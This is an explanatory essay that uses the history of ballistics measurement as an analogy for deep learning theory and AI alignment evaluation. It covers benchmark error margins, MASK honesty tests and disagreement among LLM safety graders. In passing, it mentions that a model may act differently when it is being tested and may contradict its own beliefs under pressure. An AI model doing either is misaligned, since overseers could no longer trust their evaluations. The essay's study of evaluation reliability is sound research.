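# When empirical craft gives way to predictive theory: ballistics, deep learning and AI alignment

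## Craft, empirical laws and predictive theory

Ballistics is the study of how projectiles move, and exterior ballistics covers their flight after they leave the gun. For most of the history of artillery, nobody could calculate that flight well enough to aim by, so gunners learned by firing. Between the sixteenth century and the First World War, mathematicians and artillery officers replaced part of this skill with calculation, until a French naval commission could calculate where a new gun's shells would fall after firing only a few of them.

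In deep learning, the method behind current artificial intelligence, engineers adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until its output on a large body of data comes close to what they want. They do this with great skill but, so far, rather little theory. AI alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue the aims and keep to the limits its makers intend, has even less. Early gunnery was similar, so one way to judge how far along these fields are may be to identify what had to be in place before gunners could trust a calculation, then look for the same things in the study of trained models.

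That is so far only an argument by analogy. Two fields can look alike at one stage and develop quite differently afterwards, and shells differ from trained models in ways that may matter a great deal. For example, a shell does not behave differently because it is being tested, as a model might. Ballistics can suggest questions for AI research, but whether it can supply any answers depends on how similar the two fields are, which needs to be tested separately.

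### Four levels of knowledge

A field said to lack a theory can be in any of several quite different states, so it helps to distinguish four levels: craft, empirical law, semi-empirical model and predictive theory.

Craft is practice guided by trial, skill and rules of thumb. It can be very good, but it has no calculation that predicts the result of an untried case. When France went to war with Prussia in 1870, its artillery still depended on the skill of the men who aimed the guns and the judgment of their officers. Aubin (2017) recounts in *Ballistics, fluid mechanics, and air resistance at Gâvre, 1829–1915* that the officers watched where the shells landed, when they could see it, and corrected the aim as they thought best. This method improves the next shot from the same gun but provides no figures for a gun that nobody has fired.

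An empirical law is a formula fitted to measurements, and it deserves trust only where somebody made the measurements. The French navy's artillery handbook of 1850 contained a clean example, relating a gun's elevation α to its range X:

$$\sin 3\alpha = \left(\frac{X}{P}\right)^{M}$$

Here P is the range at 30°, and M is an exponent that the navy took as 3/2 when it had no precise data. No physics went into the formula. For a gun that reaches 3,000 metres at 30°, it gives about 1,890 metres at 10°. The handbook offered it only for elevations between 10° and 30°. That restriction matters because at 60° the left side is zero, which would mean a range of zero. A law's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which it has been shown to hold. Félix Hélie, who did the calculations for the navy's proving ground at Gâvre in Brittany from 1834 until his death in 1885, thought it risky to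 use any formula outside the conditions of the trials behind it. He also liked to have several formulas for the same thing so that he wouldn't trust one of them too much.

In a semi-empirical model the equations come from theory and the key inputs come from measurement. Aubin (2010), in *'I'm Just a Mathematician'*, gives the equation at the centre of exterior ballistics:

$$dv_x = \frac{c\,v}{g}\,F(v)\,d\tau$$

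The projectile's speed is v, the horizontal part of that speed is v_x, the angle of its path to the horizontal is τ, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The form of the equation follows from Newton's laws, but two of its parts had to be measured at the proving ground. These are the drag law F(v), which gives air resistance as a function of speed, and the ballistic coefficient c, which sums up how a projectile's size, weight and shape affect its slowing (a larger c means more slowing). The equation has no neat solution for realistic drag, so calculators divided the path into short arcs, used a simple approximation of the resistance on each arc, and started each arc with the speed and angle from the end of the last. Gossot, an officer at Gâvre, used this procedure in 1887–88 to compute the firing tables of two new guns. *Ballistics during 18th and 19th centuries* (Tournès, 2013) describes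 two centuries of such work as a regular exchange between the theory of differential equations, numerical and graphical methods, and experimental measurement.

A predictive theory gives correct numbers for cases that were not used to build it, and its limits are stated. It may have the same ingredients as a semi-empirical model but differs in its record on untried cases. With a measured drag law, the Gâvre officers could compute a new gun's trajectories in advance and needed only a few shots to fit the calculation to the real weapon. The quicker method preferred by Prosper-Jules Charbonnier, president of the Gâvre Commission from 1906, held only for elevations below 15°. Within that limit, it was about as close to a predictive theory as gunnery came before the war. The French army's gunners were worse off at the end of the nineteenth century. Once they had established a gun's tables by firing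 it, they could solve most problems in the field, but they had no formula for predicting the performance of a gun that had not been built.

Philosophers of science have asked for much the same thing. *Position* (2026), a paper on what a science of AI would look like, takes six criteria for a good theory from Thomas Kuhn's *The Essential Tension* (1977). These include making correct predictions about the world and applying beyond the observations the theory was first meant to explain. The paper argues that typical AI research is so far from this pattern that it does not yet make sense to judge it by Kuhn's criteria.

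People easily mistake a good fit for a prediction. Robert Anderson, an English writer on gunnery, believed that shells fly in parabolas, the curve that Galileo had derived for a body falling freely while it moves forward. Anderson's own mortar trials did not fit this curve. In 1690 he proposed that the shell first flies straight for a certain distance, driven by what he called the impulse of the fire, and only then follows a parabola. Since he could choose the length of the straight stretch, he could match any two shots fired with the same charge at different elevations. But a model with two adjustable quantities will usually fit two data points whether or not it is true. A third shot at another elevation would have tested the model, but Benjamin Robins, the English mathematician whose experiments later discredited the parabola for fast shot, remarked that Anderson had nowhere published one.

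A theory can also be mathematically sound and still predict badly. Barrow-Green (2018), in *Euler's work on ballistics (and its precursors)*, notes that for one shot Robins considered, the parabola, which ignores air resistance, gave a range of about 17 miles, but the ball flew less than half a mile. Galileo had understood that the parabola suited only slow, heavy mortar shells, but later writers used it without that restriction.

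### From Tartaglia to the First World War

Barrow-Green's and Aubin's histories between them give these landmarks:

- 1537: Niccolò Tartaglia publishes *La nova scientia*.
- 1638: Galileo publishes his dialogues on *Two New Sciences*.
- 1742: Robins publishes *New Principles of Gunnery*.
- 1745: Leonhard Euler translates Robins into German, with a long commentary.
- 1753: Euler analyses the path of a projectile through a resisting medium.
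- 1764: H. F. Graevenitz, a German infantry officer, issues tables computed by Euler's method.
- 1829: The French navy founds the Gâvre Commission.
- 1839–40: Isidore Didion runs air-resistance trials at Metz.
- 1865: Hélie publishes his treatise on experimental ballistics.
- 1867–69: Francis Bashforth in England and Nikolai Maievski in Russia measure the drag on pointed projectiles.
- 1887–88: Gossot computes firing tables arc by arc.
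- 1896–99: The Gâvre Commission settles on an empirical drag law.
- 1915: Gâvre calls in university mathematicians.

The four levels arrived out of order. Euler had the equations and a way of solving them by 1753, but a century later Hélie was still fitting formulas to ranges. He distrusted anything derived from first principles because the theories he knew had given poor results when the Commission tried them on the beach.

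### Training, alignment and evaluation

A neural network is a long formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four ingredients. The architecture is the form of the formula, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. The data are the examples from which the network learns. The task supplies the loss, L(θ), the number that training reduces; for a language model it is the average error in predicting the next piece of text. The learning rule fixes how the weights change at each step, for example:

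$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight grows, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step depends on the learning rate, η, which is a hyperparameter (a setting that engineers choose before training).

A toy network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)² shows how gradient descent works. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the loss there is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6. The slope is now −4.8, and the next step moves w to 1.08. After enough steps, w settles near 3, where the loss is zero. A large language model has billions of weights and a much more complicated loss, but its training repeats the same kind of step many times.

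Researchers can record every weight and every value of the loss during training, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the system, in which architecture, data, task and learning rule interact. A gunner in 1700, by contrast, fired a simple iron ball but could not measure its speed. Simon and colleagues admit that the field found its training methods "largely through trial and error" and that theory plays little role in daily practice. This admission carries some weight because their paper argues that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, partly on the strength of simple regularities such as scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, amount of data and computation. They want that theory to make quantitative claims that simple experiments can check, with the conditions under which it fails stated openly, which is close to the definition of predictive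 theory above.

A network trained only on text continues a passage in whatever way its training data make likely, and the result may be useful, false or dangerous. Developers therefore train it further by showing it examples of the answers they want, or by having people or other models compare its answers and then adjusting the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. This training still changes the weights in small steps that improve a score, but the target is now what the developers want instead of the next word, which could be checked against the data. Because what they want is not written down anywhere in full, developers have to train on a stand-in for it, such as the preferences of paid raters.

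*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that intelligence concerns what systems can do, while alignment also concerns what they must not do. One success shows that a model can do something, but a prohibition has to hold in every situation the model meets, including those nobody thought to try.

An evaluation puts a model in chosen situations and scores what it does. A developer might send a model 500 differently worded requests for help with a burglary and count the refusals. The count describes those 500 requests, much as a day's firing at Gâvre described that day's shots. To use it as a prediction, the developer needs some reason to think the model will respond similarly to a 501st request, or to the same request once it can use a web browser.

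*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the deeper objection that measuring alignment in complex cases is circular. Scoring how aligned a system is requires a formal statement of the true objective it should serve. Developers train on stand-ins because they can rarely write that statement, and a reliable measure of the gap between stand-in and objective would let them design a better stand-in. The argument is strong against a single overall score for alignment, but much weaker against narrow questions, such as whether a model stops when a user tells it to, because the standard can be stated in a sentence.

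### Three conditions, and how a field could fail them

Ballistics needed reliable measurements, stable variables and validated models before its calculations were worth trusting. These conditions are useful for judging a field only if each comes with a test that the field could fail.

Measurements are reliable if separate teams using different instruments get the same value for a quantity, within a stated error, without assuming the theory they hope to check. The Gâvre Commission did not meet this standard in its first years. Its officers wanted to know how fast shot left the gun, but they could only measure the range and calculate the speed from it using an assumed drag law. If the law was wrong, the speeds were wrong too, and could hardly reveal the error. In AI, researchers can easily record quantities inside training, but the properties people most want to know about are harder to measure.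 *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field has no general theory of measurement to set standards for its evaluations. It argues that this matters in practice because how researchers measure determines which systems they can compare and which quantitative risk methods they can soundly use.

A stable variable is a quantity whose relation to the outcome stays the same when other conditions change. In 1832 Prosper Coste, a French artillery officer, supposed that air resistance grows as some power of the speed, multiplied by a coefficient. He calculated that coefficient from earlier English trials with balls of several weights and various powder charges. If he had the right power, the coefficient should be the same across the trials. It came closest to constant at a power of 2.3 for the lighter balls and nearer 2.5 for the heavier ones, so no single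 power worked for both. This showed that the law was missing something about the size or weight of the ball. A proposed measure of a model's character can be tested in the same way, by changing the model's size, its training data or the language of the conversation and checking whether the measure still relates to good behaviour as it did before. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning partly for safety reasons, including the hope that it would identify the relevant variables of large models, which implies that nobody has a settled list of them now.

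A model is validated when it has passed trials it could have failed. Charbonnier's rules for the proving ground come close to defining this. He wrote that experimenters should never fire a necessary shot without first computing every result they expect from it, and that they should run experiments in the harshest circumstances, where a disagreement between theory and trial is most likely to appear. A field fails this test if its predictions are wrong, if its researchers never commit to numbers beforehand, or if they cannot tell in advance where their model will fail.

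This condition may be the hardest of the three to meet in alignment. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* holds that benchmark scores are not enough for capable systems in wide use, and that people need to understand AI well enough to anticipate misaligned objectives. Yet people ordinarily gain such understanding by making mistakes and discovering them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that such correction works well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where they are hard to verify. An artillery officer with a bad firing table could often see his shells fall short and raise the barrel. But the paper warns that an overly optimistic assessment of an AI system's safety could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone catches the mistake.

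## How gunners first measured the speed of a shot

Galileo's theory of 1638 treats a shot's flight as two separate motions. A shot that leaves the gun at speed v and angle θ keeps its horizontal speed, v cos θ, for the whole flight, because the theory leaves out the air. Its upward speed starts at v sin θ and gravity reduces it by g every second, so the shot returns to the ground after 2v sin θ/g seconds. Multiplying the horizontal speed by this time gives the range R:

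$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

The path is a parabola, and the range is greatest at 45°. Gunners could use the formula without knowing v, since one trial shot at 45° gives v²/g, and the ranges at other angles with the same charge follow from that. A mortar that throws a shell 400 metres at 45° should throw it 200 metres at 15°, because sin 30° is one half.

Ignoring air resistance was a fair approximation for slow mortar shells. Air resistance grows with the area a projectile presents to the air, while weight grows with its volume, so the air slows a large shell less than a small ball. Under Newton's rule, resistance also grows with the square of the speed. By that rule, a 90-kilogram shell 33 centimetres across, moving at 60 metres per second, meets resistance equal to about a tenth of its weight. A lead musket ball at 520 metres per second meets resistance of more than fifty times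 its weight.

Galileo trusted the parabola for mortars because gunners fired them with little powder, as he explained in a passage that Barrow-Green reproduces. But he was less careful elsewhere, and Pringle, in *A Discourse on the Theory of Gunnery*, a speech he gave as president of the Royal Society in 1778, quotes Galileo as writing that even arrows would not "sensibly decline" from the parabola. Later writers therefore had some excuse for not limiting the parabola to shots fired with little powder.

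### A musket ball that should have flown 17 miles

Robins's *Principles of Gunnery*, the 1805 edition of his 1742 book with notes by the mathematician Charles Hutton, shows where the figure of 17 miles came from. A lead ball three-quarters of an inch across, fired from a 45-inch barrel with half its weight of powder, left the gun at nearly 1,700 feet per second. At 45° the formula gives:

$$R = \frac{1700^2}{32.2} \approx 89{,}800 \text{ feet} \approx 17 \text{ miles}$$

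Robins had rounded the speed up a little. His measurements centred on about 1,670 feet per second, which would give 16.4 miles.

He took the real range, less than half a mile, from older writers. Diego Ufano had given 797 paces for a similar gun, and Marin Mersenne had found less than 800 yards. Their guns and charges differed slightly from his, but no ordinary difference between muskets could account for a factor of 34. The formula's error was smaller for heavier shot, but still large. It gave a range of 16 miles for a 24-pound cannonball, which gunners agreed flew less than three. The formula was also wrong for slower musket balls. At 400 feet per second and an elevation of 19°, the ball flew 448 yards, while the formula gave about 1,050.

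### Why the error lasted a century

Robins had to know the ball's speed, v, to find that the formula was wrong by a factor of 34, and nobody before him could measure that speed. A ball at 1,700 feet per second covers 100 feet in about six hundredths of a second, far too short a time for the clocks of the day. Over a longer distance, the air would already have slowed the ball. The other method was to measure the range and calculate the speed from it, assuming that the ball flew in a parabola.

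Suppose a gunner in 1700 had tried this with Robins's musket. He fires at 45°, finds the ball half a mile away, and calculates a muzzle velocity of about 290 feet per second. This is a sixth of the true speed, but the theory appears to work because putting the figure back into the formula gives half a mile again. By firing at several elevations he could discover that something was wrong, as Robert Anderson had, but not how much of the discrepancy came from the air.

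Practical failures had little effect on the parabolic theory. In 1686 Edmond Halley reported that he had tried to estimate air resistance with cannonballs and could not detect it in large shot. In 1707 the secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences wrote that "geometry had done its part" and that perhaps only the instruments for pointing a gun still needed work. Nine years later de Ressons, a French artillery officer with long experience of sieges, told the academy that he had aimed mortars by the parabola as precisely as he could and had never been able to rely on the method. He concluded that there was no theory in the effects of gunpowder. Pringle, who tells these stories, found no sign that anyone at the academy answered de Ressons.

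De Ressons may have been partly right, since powder did vary. But a shell can fall short because the powder pushed it too weakly or because the air slowed it too much, and a gunner who sees only where it lands cannot tell which. Newton in 1687 and Huygens in 1690 had both argued that air resistance on fast projectiles was considerable, but neither had measured it on a shot from a gun.

### The ballistic pendulum

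The ball flew too fast for Robins to measure its speed directly, so he fired it into a heavy block hanging from an axle. The ball lodged in the block, and the two swung back together slowly enough for him to measure their speed.

The calculation has two steps. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, is the same just before and just after the blow. If the ball has mass m and speed v, and the block has mass M, they move off together at a speed V given by:

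$$mv = (M+m)V$$

The block then rises until its energy of motion has all become energy of height. If it rises by h:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M+m)V^2 = (M+m)gh, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \sqrt{2gh}$$

Putting the two together gives the speed of the ball:

$$v = \frac{M+m}{m}\sqrt{2gh}$$

If a 38-gram ball, about the weight of Robins's, hits a 25-kilogram block and raises it 3.2 centimetres, the block's speed just after the blow is √(2 × 9.81 × 0.032), or 0.79 metres per second. The ball and block together weigh 659 times as much as the ball, so the ball was moving 659 times as fast, at about 522 metres per second, or just over 1,700 feet per second.

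The first step uses momentum rather than energy because nearly all the ball's energy goes into heating and tearing the wood. The ball arrives with about 5,200 joules, and fewer than eight go into the swing. If we assumed that all the energy went into the swing, we would calculate a speed of about 20 metres per second.

A rise of three centimetres is awkward to measure on a swinging block, and Robins did not try. He fixed a ribbon to the bottom of the pendulum and passed it between two steel edges that gripped it lightly. The pendulum pulled the ribbon through as it swung back, and a pin marked where the ribbon had started. For a pendulum of length L, a straight-line swing of c corresponds to a rise of c²/2L. Substituting this for h gives:

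$$V = c\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}$$

The speed is therefore proportional to the length of ribbon. Robins's block hung 66 inches below the axle, so a rise of 3.2 centimetres corresponds to a swing of about 33 centimetres, which is easy to measure with a ruler.

Robins's pendulum was an iron bar with a broad plate at the bottom and a thick piece of wood screwed to it. It weighed just over 56 pounds and hung from three poles. The wood was essential because a lead ball shattered when it hit bare iron, and the fragments flew back hard enough to lodge in any wood nearby. He had learned "by hazardous experience" both this and that ordinary musket barrels tended to burst. He advised others to take precautions because such risks brought no honour. He also kept the gun at least 16 feet away so that the blast of the powder would not push the pendulum. At least one of his readings with a large charge was too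 high partly because of the blast.

### A correction for where the ball strikes

The simple formula treats the pendulum as if all its mass were at the point where the ball hits. A real pendulum has its mass spread along its length, and the same ball swings it further by striking low down than by striking near the axle. The full calculation uses four distances from the axle: a to the centre of gravity, i to the point of impact, r to the ribbon and o to the centre of oscillation. The distance o is the length of a simple pendulum (a small weight on a light string) that would swing in the same time.

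The ball's turning effect, mvi, sets the pendulum rotating at a rate ω, and the pendulum resists in proportion to Mao:

$$mvi = Mao\,\omega$$

If the pendulum then draws out a length of ribbon c, conservation of energy gives ω = (c/r)√(g/o). Leaving out the small mass of the ball, its speed is:

$$v = \frac{M}{m}\cdot\frac{a\,c}{i\,r}\sqrt{g\,o}$$

In Robins's example, the pendulum weighed 674 times as much as the ball. The distances a, i and r were 52, 66 and 71⅛ inches. He timed 200 small swings at 253 seconds, which puts o at about 62⅔ inches. One shot drew out 17¼ inches of ribbon, for which the formula gives a speed of about 1,670 feet per second.

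Robins printed 1,641, partly because he had calculated the height to which the point of impact rose instead of the height to which the centre of oscillation rose. arc.id.au's *Benjamin Robins on Ballistics*, which reworks his propositions in modern algebra, attributes the rest of the difference to rounding. Robins corrected the rule in *An account of his book 'New principles of gunnery'*, read to the Royal Society on 14 April 1743, and explained that the error affected only the worked example, not his tables. Leonhard Euler had not seen this paper when he translated the book, and corrected the calculation independently.

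The error was under two per cent, but it shows that the pendulum's accuracy depended on the mechanics used to interpret its motion. The formula also assumes that the ball stays in the block, but Robins found that balls slower than 400 or 500 feet per second bounced off. A ball that bounces back gives the pendulum a bigger push than one that sticks, so the formula overestimates the ball's speed.

### Two routes to the same speed

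Robins had a second way to find the speed, which tested the pendulum's accuracy better than repeated readings could. He burned gunpowder in a closed vessel and measured the gas it gave off, which at ordinary temperature filled 244 times the volume of the powder. He then heated air in an iron tube until the tube glowed and found that the air expanded about fourfold. If burning powder was as hot as the glowing iron, its gas would push on the ball with about 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Assuming that the pressure fell as the gas expanded along the barrel, he calculated that the ball should leave at about 1,670 feet per second, the same speed he found with the pendulum.

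Robins compared the two methods in 61 numbered shots, using barrels from 7 to 45 inches long and charges that varied sixfold. According to arc.id.au, the results typically differed by about two per cent. For a few shots they differed by 11 per cent, which Robins blamed on damp and wind, but he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. The temperature of burning powder was also a guess, so the close match in the first example may be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain why the theory could follow how speed changed from one barrel to another. The theory was less accurate for very small charges, predicting about 480 feet per second where he measured about 400.

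### What the pendulum showed about the air

By moving the pendulum further from the gun, Robins could measure how much speed the ball lost on the way. At 25, 75 and 125 feet he found 1,670, 1,550 and 1,425 feet per second. The slowing over the first 50 feet of that stretch is:

$$\frac{1670^2 - 1550^2}{2 \times 50} \approx 3{,}860 \text{ feet per second, per second}$$

That deceleration is 120 times the acceleration of gravity, so the air pushed back on the one-twelfth-pound ball with a force of about 10 pounds. Newton's rule gives about 4½ pounds. Robins repeated the comparison at other speeds.

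| Speed of the ball (feet per second) | How Robins found the resistance | Resistance compared with Newton's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 falling to 1,550 | pendulum at 25 and 75 feet | 2.2 times |
| 1,690 falling to 1,300 | pendulum at 25 and 175 feet | 2.4 to 2.7 times |
| 1,180 falling to 950 | pendulum at 25 and 250 feet | 1.6 times |
| 400 at the muzzle | time of flight over water | 1.8 times |

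Robins summed this up by saying that resistance at high speed was nearly three times Newton's value. Hutton wrote in his notes that three was "certainly too great", based on both Robins's figures and Hutton's own later trials with cannonballs. The first row also comes from a single shot at each distance. Robins thought each speed might be off by up to 20 feet per second, so the true loss over those 50 feet could have been from 80 to 160 feet per second. Robins's later trials, in which he averaged several shots, make it hard to doubt that resistance was much greater than Newton's rule predicted.

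The last row looks odd because its excess is larger than the one in the row above, whereas Robins believed that the excess disappeared at low speeds. If his slowest balls bounced off the block, the pendulum would have overstated their speed, and the air would have seemed to slow them more than it did. Whatever the cause, the figures for slow shot were less reliable than those for fast shot.

Barrow-Green quotes Euler calling Robins's method "one of the most ingenious and useful discoveries in artillery". This was generous, since Robins had attacked Euler's work on mechanics in print in 1739. Euler's 1745 translation of Robins's book ran to 720 pages, against 152 in the original, mostly because Euler added his own commentary. Yet when Euler calculated the path of a projectile in 1753, he assumed that air resistance was proportional to the square of the speed at all speeds. Robins's measurements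 had already shown that this was wrong for fast shot. The assumption made the calculation manageable, and the search for a better law took up much of the next century.

### The force Euler denied

Robins also noticed that musket balls curve sideways. He fixed a barrel to a heavy carriage, fired 16 shots at a board a foot and a half square from 180 feet away, and missed only once. If the small errors at that distance had come from aim alone, they would have grown to about three yards at 760 yards. But with a smaller charge, which should have disturbed the barrel less, the balls landed up to 100 yards to the right or left. Some force other than gravity must have curved their path.

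Robins suggested that the ball was deflected because it picked up a spin and so met the air unequally on its two sides. Euler rejected this and blamed irregularities in the ball's shape. Hutton also thought that badly made balls accounted for most of the deflection. Nobody could decide between these explanations from scattered shots alone, because nobody had measured how the balls were spinning. In later range tests, however, Robins related the direction of the deflection to the direction of the spin, according to Steele (2004) in *Robins, Benjamin*.

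He was right about the force. Heinrich Magnus demonstrated in 1853 that a spinning ball or cylinder curves as it moves through a fluid. Physics Today's *Heinrich Magnus* explains that a spinning ball drags air round with it, which lowers the pressure on one side, and the ball moves towards that side. Euler was a much better mathematician, but mathematics could not settle a dispute about a quantity that neither man had measured directly.

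### Slower objects and larger guns

Steele's *Muskets and Pendulums* describes the whirling arm, which Robins built to measure air resistance at speeds too low for the pendulum. He fixed an object to the end of the arm and spun it through the air at a few feet per second. He tested pyramids and sloping plates as well as balls, and found that the same shape could meet quite different resistance when he turned it to face another way. Newton's theory did not properly account for this. Neither instrument could reach the wide range of speeds between the arm's few feet per second and the pendulum's several hundred.

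Robins's work also left a gap in shot size, because he had used musket balls of about an ounce and an army needed to know about cannon. From 1775 Hutton and a group of artillery officers at Woolwich repeated the experiments with balls of one to three pounds, and later of six. Heavier shot needed a heavier pendulum block. Bashforth's *A Revised Account of the Bashforth Chronograph* records that Hutton's pendulum grew from between 500 and 600 pounds in 1783 to 2,099 a few years later. A Woolwich pendulum built after 1815 weighed 7,408 pounds, and the French one at Metz, filled with sand, weighed about 13,000. In 1855 the British government bought a pendulum twenty feet high, but nobody ever used it for a course of experiments. A model of it made for the exhibition of 1862 reportedly cost £800.

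Comparisons with larger pendulums of different designs revealed that twisting had affected the smaller ones' measurements. Isidore Didion, who directed the Metz trials, found that measured resistance fell as the instruments became more rigid. Robins had hung his block from one bar, which could twist, and got the highest values. Hutton used two bars, and the Metz team used four and got the lowest values. Didion concluded that Hutton's figures were too high. Bashforth, with a better instrument, later agreed but thought that Didion had overcorrected and that Hutton had been closer to the truth between 1,200 and 1,700 feet per second.

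### Measuring without assuming the answer

A measurement can depend on any amount of theory, as long as it doesn't depend on the theory being tested. Robins needed the laws of momentum and of the pendulum to calculate a shot's speed from the pendulum's swing. But neither law involves air resistance, and people had tested both on other things. He could therefore use the pendulum to test a theory of air resistance without assuming one.

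The French navy broke this rule in its first trials at Gâvre, ninety years after Robins had shown how to follow it. In the summers of 1830, 1831 and 1832, five officers and up to seventy men fired guns along a beach, where each shot left a mark in the wet sand. They standardised the powder, guns and shot and noted the weather. This care made their ranges accurate, but they still calculated muzzle velocities from those ranges and an assumed drag law, so the velocities depended on that law however carefully they fired.

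The navy's gunners could have measured the speed of their shot with a pendulum, though Aubin notes that Hutton's use of it with large guns was still little known in France at the time. Experimenters at Gâvre later knew that Newton's rule for air resistance failed at high speed. Without pendulum measurements, they usually compensated by assuming that shot left the gun faster when the barrel pointed higher. They had no good physical reason to assume this, because the same charge in the same barrel should give very nearly the same speed at 5° as at 15°. A pendulum in front of the muzzle could have confirmed it.

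### Bashforth's chronograph

The pendulum had a serious weakness for studying air resistance: it stopped the ball, so it gave only one speed per shot. To find how much speed a ball lost in flight, experimenters had to compare different shots and assume they had all started at the same speed. Francis Bashforth, who taught applied mathematics to artillery officers at Woolwich, wanted to follow a single shot along its flight. The army's advisers were content with their existing electrical instruments, but Bashforth objected that these provided no way to check their results, so he began building his own in 1864.

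His chronograph recorded times on a sheet of paper wrapped round a spinning cylinder. Two markers, each held in place by an electromagnet, drew spirals on the paper as the cylinder turned. A clock broke the current to one magnet every second, which made its marker jump, marking the seconds on the paper. The other magnet's current ran through a row of screens, usually 150 feet apart, each strung with weighted threads. When the shot cut a thread, a spring flew up and broke the current for about a fiftieth of a second, which made the other marker jump. The distance between its jumps gave the time the shot took to travel between screens.

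In one round, a pointed shot of nearly 24 pounds took 0.11603 seconds to pass from the fourth screen to the fifth and 0.11844 seconds from the fifth to the sixth. Dividing the 150 feet between screens by each time gives average speeds of 1,293 and 1,266 feet per second. The air slowed this shot at about seven times the acceleration of gravity, compared with 120 times for Robins's musket ball. A single round gave up to nine such times, so the measurement no longer depended on the next charge of powder being exactly the same.

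The absolute speeds were a little less certain. In 1865 Bashforth ran his chronograph beside one of the older electrical instruments, and at about 1,500 feet per second the two differed by a nearly constant 20 feet per second. A constant error of that size would hardly affect the loss of speed from screen to screen, which he needed to find the resistance.

Having many records of one shot also gave Bashforth the check he wanted. If a shot slows steadily, the times between screens should lengthen regularly, and a bad reading will stand out. He used this to correct his times slightly, often in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The corrections relied on a little theory, because they assumed that air resistance does not change suddenly with speed. Bashforth acknowledged the assumption and said it might fail between 1,000 and 1,100 feet per second.

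That is close to the speed of sound, where Robins had claimed in the 1740s that the resistance changed sharply. Hutton had denied this. Smoothing the times would tend to hide a real change, but one still appeared in Bashforth's results, which makes his evidence for it stronger than if he had been looking for it.

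## How reliable measurements of alignment are

Robins had good reason to trust his pendulum, because a separate calculation from the pressure of burning powder gave nearly the same speeds. Producing an alignment score takes more steps. Researchers write a set of situations, run a model through them, and have a grader (often another model) mark what it did. They then report the average mark in a table under a label such as "honesty".

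A model's score on an honesty test may change when someone repeats or rewords the test, or when a different grader marks the answers. Even a consistent score may measure something other than honesty. And a model that is honest throughout a test may not be honest elsewhere.

### Repeating and rewording a test

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Averaging over many prompts deals with most of this. If a model passes a proportion p of n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

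$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MASK tests honesty by checking whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or a developer's instructions push it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model released with different safeguards, gives results on 904 MASK prompts. A score of 70% on that many prompts would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a two-point gap between models could easily be chance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

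Anthropic's own audit is larger, with about 4,100 investigations per model. It starts from about 2,100 written instructions, and two other models act as investigators, each playing out the conversation scenarios once with the model under test. Anthropic publishes the average scores with 95% confidence intervals. One score measures how consistently the model behaves when an investigator re-runs the same scenario or a similar one.

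A margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing these prompts from a larger pool of similar ones, not the effect of rewording them. Bean and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, and that benchmarks made from human exams seldom reveal this because exams rarely include the same question in several wordings.

Graders' verdicts also depend on how an answer is phrased. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six grading models would reach the same verdict on the same answer in different words. GPT-4o-Mini answered 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms. Google Translate then put each request and answer into five other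 languages, and GPT-4o-Mini rewrote each answer from the first group in ten ways, for example more formally or at greater length. The graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether it was safe.

Across languages, most graders agreed with themselves more than 90% of the time. But a grader that calls nearly everything safe will agree with itself whatever it reads, so statisticians correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two sets of verdicts:

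$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the verdicts had nothing to do with the answers. If two graders each call 95% of answers safe, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²). Suppose they actually agree on 92%. Kappa is then 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way for more than two sets of verdicts, and gives these results for the question of whether an answer was safe:

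| Grader | Advice: raw agreement across languages | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined | 85% | 0.50 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |

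The undefined value arises because GPT-4o-Mini, which had written the answers, gave every piece of advice the same verdict. Every other grader was more consistent on violence and crime than on advice. The low values for advice show that when nearly all verdicts are the same, 99% agreement is almost no evidence that a grader can recognise an unsafe answer. They don't prove that the graders are bad, because alpha is unstable in such cases and poor translation may explain some of the changes.

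### Agreement between graders

Graders disagreed even on the original English text. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether the English advice requests were safe, Llama-3.3-70B classed 81% of them as safe and Gemma-3-27B only 13%. Gemma-3-27B put most of the rest in a middle category for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Claude-Haiku-4.5 marked most of the answers to these requests as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. More trials would not settle this kind of disagreement, because the graders apply different definitions of "safe".

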